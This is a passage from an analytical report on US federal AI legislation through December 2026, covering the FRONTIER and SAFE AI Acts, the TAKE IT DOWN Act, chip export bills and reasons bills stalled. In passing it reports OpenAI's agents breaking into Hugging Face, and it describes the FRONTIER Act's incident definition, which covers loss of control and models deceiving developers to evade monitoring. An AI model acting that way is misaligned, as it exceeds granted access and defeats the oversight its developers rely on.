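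The draft would have preempted state and local laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. It exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws that apply to all products, and claims under common law, the rules courts make through their decisions. Tech Times' headline about freezing "consumer protections" overstated the effect, because most state consumer laws on AI deal with how companies use it. The House moratorium of 2025 had been broader, covering nearly every kind of AI system and automated decision for ten years.

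Roll Call reported that Trahan's office listed some of the state laws the draft would preempt, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its watermark law. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," meaning that federal rules would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce those rules. But the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

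The line between development and use would also have been hard to draw. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. This rule covers use, but a company may have to change how it trains the model to comply. A developer could then argue in court that the law regulates development. Some of the draft's opponents thought its preemption would reach further than its sponsors intended.

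### Who rejected it

The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity" of the moment. Labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had already started running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace the existing floor of state laws with a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and its bipartisan support, but thought its federal protections were too weak to justify what states would give up.

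In July, Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good overall. He wanted Congress to fix the draft. This suggests that the preemption clause drove away people who would otherwise have supported it.

Objections also came from the right and from industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the draft a non-starter, and that some in the industry disliked the audits and the duty to share data. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee.

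The draft combined preemption with regulation to win over both sides, but it had lost part of each. Companies had less reason to accept audits in exchange for preemption while the White House was offering to seek it on easier terms. Once three large states had passed frontier laws, safety groups also had less reason to accept preemption, even though those laws were weaker than the draft in some respects.

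### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill that kept the draft's rules for frontier developers and left out its provisions on jobs, research and cybersecurity. On July 23 they and the same four colleagues introduced it as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act.

The bill sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

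| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with the government; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
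| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization to keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate |

Counting spending closes a gap in the June draft. A company with billions of dollars from investors and few sales could have trained a very powerful model without reaching $500 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, put roughly five companies in the top tier.

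A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. SB 53 leaves most of the content of those frameworks to the companies.

The Under Secretary would have less freedom over who is covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Newsom had raised a version of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

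### How the audits and emergency orders would work

The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, and neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other. Very large developers would also need a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." These assessors would have access to unredacted records at any time.

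The bill treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. This could permit serious risks. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, could pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion. The result would depend heavily on the assessors' estimates, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the probability of such disasters.

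Assessors have an incentive to go easy on the companies that pay them. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an organization's license if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard. The organization could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives assessors a reason to document problems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the organizations remained independent of the AI industry.

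The definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. Any unauthorized access to a model's weights (its parameters) counts, even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control over a model also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a licensed assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court in Washington, D.C. Defying an order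 could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The June draft granted no such power, and neither did Biden's or Trump's executive orders. Under SB 1047, California would have had to sue first. The FRONTIER Act would also limit federal officials to this procedure by barring other agencies from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

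### The narrower preemption clause

The sponsors limited preemption to the subjects the bill covers. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting in frontier AI. They could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. California's law on training data summaries, which Trahan's office had listed among the laws the June draft would preempt, probably falls outside the new clause because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

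The sponsors named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws they were targeting. Governor Pritzker had signed SB 315 17 days earlier. The June preemption would have ended after three years, but the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no expiry date, so the narrower preemption might also have lasted longer.

Some critics of the June draft were pleased with the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes the auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, and praised its auditing rules and narrower preemption. AVERI has an interest in audits, but Purser had also expressed concerns about the earlier version. *Congress moves at tech pace* was more critical because the sponsors had dropped the whistleblower protections. Employees could still report an incident to the Under Secretary,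 but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

### September's letters and the Senate bill that did not appear

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face the same week that the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, and by September the incident had changed how members talked about AI. On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur." They wrote that dozens of bipartisan bills had already cleared committee, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). By a stricter count, eleven AI bills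 had cleared committee, and none had reached the House floor.

Obernolte, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee on technology, signed the letter, publicly asking his own party's leaders for floor time. Committee approval had not been enough for the CREATE AI Act in 2024 either, and the FRONTIER Act did not even have that.

The Senate seemed closer to a deal. On September 10, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) said the Commerce Secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were meeting it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe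 models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate on September 16 to call for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a strong federal floor that would leave states free to go further (ARI, 2026). The signers ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They were willing to support federal regulation, but not to give up state laws in exchange.

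Nobody seems to have introduced the Senate bill. In early December, Transformer's reporters called a House proposal the only bipartisan frontier bill, which would be wrong if the senators had introduced theirs. As in 2023, a report that legislation was days away proved unreliable.

Companies were also circulating drafts. In October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also worried that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in a stronger one. That concern helps explain why safety groups would oppose a bill that was better than having no federal rules.

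### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. By the start of December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes in the last weeks of the current Congress.

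The result helps a frontier bill most in the House, where Democratic leaders will choose what comes to a vote and can pass a bill without any Republicans. In the Senate, Democrats will still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would be much harder, because it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. At least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats.

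Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. This makes further state AI laws more likely, so companies would gain more from federal preemption and Democrats would give up more by agreeing to it.

### The federal ceiling becomes a floor

On November 19, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that its federal rules would be a floor and states could enforce stricter ones. The same day, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, who represents Utah, said it would let her state set its own safeguards. Earlier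 that year, the White House had pressed Utah's legislators to drop an AI safety bill.

The three sponsors released a discussion draft about two weeks later. The table compares it with the three versions of the Obernolte-Trahan proposal.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (Trahan's November revision) | SAFE AI Act (November outline, later draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
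| State laws | Overrides laws on the development of AI models for three years | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Stricter state laws stand | Stricter state laws stand |
| Audits | Licensed private auditors for developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed assessors for the very large | Still relies on licensed private assessors | Government evaluators inside companies |
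| Enforcement | Fines up to $1 million a day; injunctions | Fines up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders, with fines up to $10 million a day for defying them | Government can still block dangerous models | Civil penalties; government can block releases; developers liable for some harm to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the four. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. A developer would be liable if its model took unintended actions that harmed someone outside the company.

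CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep humans involved in developing the models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would build their own successors. No earlier federal proposal had dealt directly with the pace of development.

The main weakness is the schedule. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start 18 months after enactment, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Some audits may come sooner without a statute, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The hiring would follow the companies' September accord with Trump.

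Trahan lost some Republican support because of the revisions. She has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version. She probably accepted preemption in July partly to keep him, since a Republican House was unlikely to pass a bill without it. After the election, she needed him less to pass a bill in the House, but a bill without Republican backing will have more trouble in the Senate and at the White House. Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act, so at least one Republican will back a floor. But Republican leaders spent 2025 trying to pass a ceiling, and the White House still wanted one in March.

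A third bill, the MONITOR Act, introduced by Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman had proposed this idea to senators in 2023 and rejected it in 2025. Hashim and colleagues noted that none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws and called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Democrats wrote two of the bills without a formal Republican co-sponsor, so the shift is clearer among Democrats than in Congress as a whole.

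None of the three bills had passed either chamber by early December. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still consulting experts and the committees with jurisdiction over it.

### The dispute over a select committee

Democrats now have to decide which committees will write an AI bill. One option is a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject with members from several standing committees. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee on AI, with members from both chambers. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a House select committee on AI.

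The argument for a select committee is that AI falls under too many committees. The House sent even the slimmed-down FRONTIER Act to two of them, and the June draft's sections on layoffs, fraud and research would have involved several more. Each chair could have delayed the parts in his or her jurisdiction. But in November Semafor reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions.

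A select committee would speed up legislation only if the House or Senate let it send bills to the floor. The House has usually denied its select committees that power. They can investigate and make recommendations, but must leave the drafting to standing committees. Such a panel would have much the same limits as Schumer's forums. It could also give committee chairs a reason to wait for its report, as House leaders did with the 2024 task force.

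On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

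## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and other narrow measures that advanced

While the broad AI bills stalled, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. A few other narrow measures have also advanced, most of them in the yearly defense bill.

### What the act bans and what platforms must do

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries," which are images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

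The act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to give people a way to report such images, and to remove a reported image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe about $53 million. The FTC enforces this part of the act, and victims cannot sue under it.

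The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty does not apply to a company that makes an image generator but does not host images. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which xAI is fighting in court, goes further by covering the tool itself. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, thinks the apps are harmful but called the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Congress avoided much of the overbreadth problem by punishing the publication of particular images of real people.

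### Why it passed

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but it was dropped from the year-end spending deal. They reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on February 13. The House followed on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, using its fast suspension procedure. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) called the result "a resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation" in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP.

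The harm that the TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed was easy to understand, and victims could describe it themselves. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make nude images of her and spread them on Snapchat. Senator Ted Cruz often recounted that the images stayed up for nearly nine months, until his office intervened. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill in March 2025, and her husband asked Congress to pass it. Republicans who might have objected to a new rule for technology companies therefore had the White House's approval to support this one.

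Platforms including Meta, Snap, TikTok and X supported the bill too. They probably had little to lose, since large platforms already removed such images under their own policies, and the act shields them from liability if they remove something in good faith that turns out to be lawful.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoided a general fight over preemption because it left alone the laws that nearly every state already had against publishing intimate images without consent. It also does not preempt the states' own takedown rules, according to the National Law Review.

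How much each of these factors mattered is unclear, but two comparisons help. The first is with December 2024, when the bill had the same main terms and Berry's case behind it but died inside a larger package. By the following spring, the first lady was campaigning for it, Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and leaders gave the bill its own votes. The second is with the DEFIANCE Act, which deals with the same harm but would let victims sue. The Senate passed it for a second time in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. The right to sue may have made it harder to pass in the House, whose Republican leaders had opposed exposing AI developers to trial lawyers.

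### The free-speech objections

Critics mostly accepted the criminal ban and objected to the removal duty. The digital rights group EFF argued that 48 hours is too short to check whether a request is genuine, so platforms will delete lawful images or rely on automated filters that make mistakes. A platform can be fined for leaving an image up but faces no penalty for removing one wrongly. Representative Thomas Massie, one of the two Republicans who voted no, warned that the act could be abused.

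Some advocates for victims shared this concern. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long campaigned to make this conduct a federal crime, opposed the removal provision because it lacked safeguards against false reports and because the FTC might enforce it selectively. Trump added to that second worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Two weeks later he fired the commission's two Democratic members.

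Supporters replied that a request must include a signature, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent, and that every extra day an image stays online does more damage. Platforms have handled copyright complaints in a similar way since 1998. But copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, and it penalizes knowingly false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither protection, and Congress could have added both without giving up the 48-hour deadline, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point. The act does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive, so it is hard to measure how often they remove lawful images.

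### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had a year to prepare before the removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. Eight days before that date, the FTC sent letters to major platforms. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. According to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, the agency intended to enforce the law "vigorously."

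The FTC said in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was already investigating violations, but it does not appear to have announced a case against a platform by early December. Most of its visible work has been guidance. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which covers platforms that miss the deadline, and it planned a December event to teach librarians about the law. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of cases does not show that the agency is neglecting the act. Without a case, though, nobody yet knows how the FTC will treat a platform that removes most images but misses some.

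### What Congress has enacted since 2023

Every yearly defense law since 2023 has contained AI provisions, mostly instructions to the Defense Department. The law for fiscal year 2026 went furthest. The Senate passed it 77–20 and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The law included the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on technologies such as AI and advanced chips. The act binds private investors but does not regulate how anyone in the United States builds or uses AI.

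| Law | Signed | Main AI provisions | Duties on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense law for fiscal 2024 | December 2023 | A contest for tools that detect and watermark AI-made content; rewards for finding flaws in military AI | None of general reach |
| Defense law for fiscal 2025 | December 2024 | Pilot programs; a policy of keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | None of general reach |
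| TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | A ban on publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | Platforms must remove images within 48 hours |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act | July 2025 | Money for AI in defense and energy research | None, after the Senate struck the moratorium on state laws |
| Defense law for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | A Pentagon committee on advanced AI; a ban on the department's use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models | Limits on investment in Chinese AI |

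Other spending laws also mention AI or fund agencies' AI programs, so the list could be longer, but it would still include no broad AI law. Congress passed only one of the five, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, mainly to address a harm from AI, and even that is debatable because the act applies equally to real photographs. Forecasting questions could therefore differ on whether to count it as an AI law.

### The chip controls in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

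The measures closest to becoming law in early December 2026 were three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. In July, Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, agreed to put them in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that leaders negotiate before a bill reaches the floor. The details below come from Roll Call and from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which relays some Bloomberg reporting.

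- The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar products to China for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, which the administration lets Nvidia sell to China case by case.
- The Chip Security Act, sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton, would require ways of tracking advanced chips after export, and would make exporters report chips that end up in the wrong place.
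- The MATCH Act, sponsored by Republican Pete Ricketts with Schumer and others, would give allied countries 150 days to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, such as the Dutch firm ASML.

These bills had strong support in committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42–0, and the other two also passed by large bipartisan majorities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter to congressional leaders. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that American Compass and Heritage Action, two other conservative groups, also signed the letter.

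Most of the industry lobbied hard against all three, with Anthropic a notable exception. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a letter warning that tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could ask permission to service restricted machines there instead of being banned from doing so. Beijing also protested in a statement, which Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

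The industry's argument about distrust is reasonable, since buyers may not want equipment that reports its location to a foreign government. But the smuggling that tracking is meant to catch does happen. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3 that he believed computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The 18-month ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because the administration already prohibits Blackwell sales to China. Its main effect would be to stop the president from allowing them in a trade deal.

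Banks's office said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the bill would write Trump's own restrictions into law, while Lawfare described it as Congress's answer to the administration's new export policy, which critics considered too loose. Banks's description made it easier for Republicans to limit a president of their own party without appearing to oppose him.

A similar measure failed a year earlier. In September 2025 Wicker proposed requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American firms before selling them to China, as Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill.

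The 2026 bills also stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats voted in July against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Banks's office republished. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate had only a committee-approved text.

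Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, endorsed the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that leaders expected to release the final bill within days. The measures were then likely to pass but were not yet law.

### The bill on data centers' electricity costs

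The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September 2026. Its sponsors, Republican Gabe Evans and Democrat Kathy Castor, wanted data centers to pay for the power plants and transmission lines they need. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), Castor said that household electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half. She did not say how much of the increase data centers caused.

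The bill would require state utility commissions to consider a federal standard under which large new projects cover the full cost of the upgrades they cause. In the version a subcommittee approved in June, the standard applied to projects above 100 megawatts, according to Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026). Each state could reject the standard, as BTW Media pointed out, so the bill itself would not make any data center pay.

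This weakness probably helped the bill pass the Energy and Commerce Committee by 52–0 in July. States kept their authority, and companies could argue their case again before each commission. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, voted for it but said that such bills "don't go far enough," according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the bill "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the midterms. Republican Jon Husted sponsored a Senate companion, but the Senate does not appear to have passed either version by early December.

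### What the successful measures had that the broad bills lacked

None of these measures needed a new regulator or asked Congress to decide how companies should build AI. None overrode state AI laws, so members did not have to choose between the industry and their own governors. Each also dealt with a problem that voters and members cared about before the AI debate, such as sexual abuse, competition with China or electricity prices. At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren said that people opposed helping China's military "no matter your view of AI regulation generally" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She promised to fight for AI regulation in the next Congress, but she did not need senators to agree with her about it to win their votes on chips.

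Industry support helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the chip bills have advanced without it. A committee chairman was willing to put them in the defense bill, where export controls fit more naturally than preemption had in 2025. Revelations about smuggling then made it harder to side publicly with Nvidia.

Narrow scope alone was not enough to pass a bill. The CREATE AI Act put no duties on companies and still died in 2024 without a floor vote. Its main benefit was computing power for researchers, which few voters would have missed.

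## Which explanations fit the cases

Observers usually give one of six explanations for why most of the predicted federal AI laws did not pass: most bills fail anyway; negotiators could not agree on preemption and private lawsuits; industry lobbying and campaign money stopped the bills; the 2024 election and competition with China changed Congress's priorities; executive orders and state laws reduced the pressure to legislate; or no crisis forced Congress to act. Several of these can be true at once, but each predicts something different about which bills should have failed and when, so the cases can help show which explanations fit.

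### Most bills fail

If AI bills failed only because most bills fail, Congress should have enacted them at about the same rate as other bills, and most should have died in committee.

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented at a 2025 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, has data that can test this. It tracks 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. Of these, 89 stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired, 13 sat on a calendar and one was voted down. Three passed, none of them on AI safety. The remaining four are unaccounted for.

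AI bills appear to have passed about as often as other bills, even though those from 2025 had only a few months to pass before the data ended. Three of the 150 AI bills counted by Khan and colleagues passed, or 2%, while Congress enacted between 1.7% and 3.9% of all bills in each term from 2017 to 2024. Khan and colleagues instead compare the share of bills that either passed or were rejected, which is a less useful measure. They report 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for all bills, but their own counts give four AI bills in 150, or 2.7%. A later position paper, *Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, repeats the 4.23%.

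Other counts give similar rates from different totals. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which tested whether language models can predict what happens to bills, used a historical rate of 14 laws from 558 bills, or 2.5%. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites 181 AI bills in Congress in 2023 alone, more than the Brennan Center seems to have listed for a two-year term. The totals depend on whether a researcher includes bills that only fund research or mention AI in passing.

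The NeurIPS study also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the extra debate that a broad coalition brings. I doubt this result. They tested twelve features of the bills, and the p-value for the number of sponsors was 0.027. If the features were independent and none had a real effect, there would be about a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low. They say they corrected for this, but unless 0.027 is the corrected figure, it doesn't meet the usual corrected threshold of about 0.004. The classification could also produce the pattern by itself, because a bill with many sponsors is more likely to get some attention in committee and so count as "stalled" instead of "no action."

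The base rate explains less about the states. A newer study, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that states enact them at eight times the federal rate. If the federal rate is about 2%, the state rate is about 16%, close to the 12% to 16% that MultiState's figures imply. The study modeled separately whether a bill got a floor vote and whether it then became law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a vote, and support from both parties mattered most for enactment. These are correlations, and leaders may send the most contentious bills to specialist committees.

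The base rate also doesn't show which bills will pass. Schumer was majority leader, which should have given his project much better odds than an average bill, but it did not even produce legislative text. The base rate was a good reason to doubt the 2023 predictions, but it doesn't explain well what went wrong.

### Preemption and private lawsuits

According to the second explanation, Republicans and business groups will not accept a federal law without preemption, Democrats and consumer groups will not accept one that weakens state law, and the two sides also disagree about letting individuals sue. If this is right, bills should fail over preemption and the right to sue, and bills that avoid both issues should do better. In 2025, R Street Institute wrote that AI legislation was "haunted by the ghosts" of Congress's earlier failures on privacy.

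The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to a deal. It was also partly an AI bill, since it would have made companies with large data holdings assess the effects of their algorithms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), its sponsors compromised on both clauses:

- Federal law would override most state privacy laws, but it would spare sixteen categories of state law, along with specific statutes such as Illinois's law on biometric data.
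- Individuals could sue, but only from two years after enactment, and only after notifying the Federal Trade Commission or their state's attorney general.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, 2022, and in August, 48 public interest groups urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, to move it forward. She declined to support it as written, saying it did not guarantee the same protections as California's privacy law, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. The House never voted on it. The Nexus of Privacy's year-end review, *That's a wrap (for now)*, attributed the bill's failure to objections from California, Washington, Maine and other states to its preemption of state law.

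The bill also faced objections in the Senate from Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee that would have handled it and complained of "major enforcement holes." Preemption was probably not her main objection, because an analysis for Brookings found that her own later drafts were virtually identical to the House bill on that point. Axios' *Online privacy bill faces daunting roadblocks* (2022) named company lobbying and tension between the two chambers as other causes.

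In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, agreed on a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. That removed the obstacle in the Senate committee, but House Republican leaders opposed the bill. Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* attributes this mainly to the right to sue. In June the sponsors released a third version that dropped the provisions on civil rights and on letting consumers opt out of important decisions made by algorithms. But on June 27, two minutes before the markup was due to begin, a staff member announced that it was cancelled, Axios (2024) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the cancellation as a chance to improve the language on preemption and lawsuits, and recommended as models the privacy laws of Texas and Virginia, which don't let individuals sue.

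A Democratic speaker stopped the first bill over preemption, and Republican leaders stopped the second over lawsuits. In both cases, party leaders rejected a compromise that their own members had accepted in committee. This suggests that a deal between a committee's two senior members is not enough to pass a bill.

The AI cases from 2025 on follow the same pattern. Republicans could not pass preemption without federal rules, and the 2026 draft that offered both lost support on each side. According to LawAI, Jay Obernolte looked for a Democratic partner for months before Lori Trahan agreed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) described preemption as a losing issue with voters and noted that more than 250 state lawmakers had opposed it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which included neither preemption nor a right for victims to sue, passed almost unanimously, while the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims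 sue, is still not law.

But this explanation doesn't fit the 2024 bills. The CREATE AI Act and the bill on the AI Safety Institute neither overrode state laws nor created a right to sue, and both failed to pass. Schumer's group never got far enough to argue over the clauses in detail.

### Lobbying and campaign money

If industry influence decided the outcome, bills that AI companies opposed should have failed and bills they supported should have passed. Campaign money should also have changed the votes of the members it helped or threatened.

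Lobbying is hard to measure because companies disclose which issues they lobbied on but report a single spending total for all of them, so the filings don't show how much any company spent on AI. The best available figure is the OpenSecrets count of organizations that lobbied on AI, which almost tripled in 2023. Industry resistance could explain that increase, but so could many organizations wanting to know what Congress was planning.

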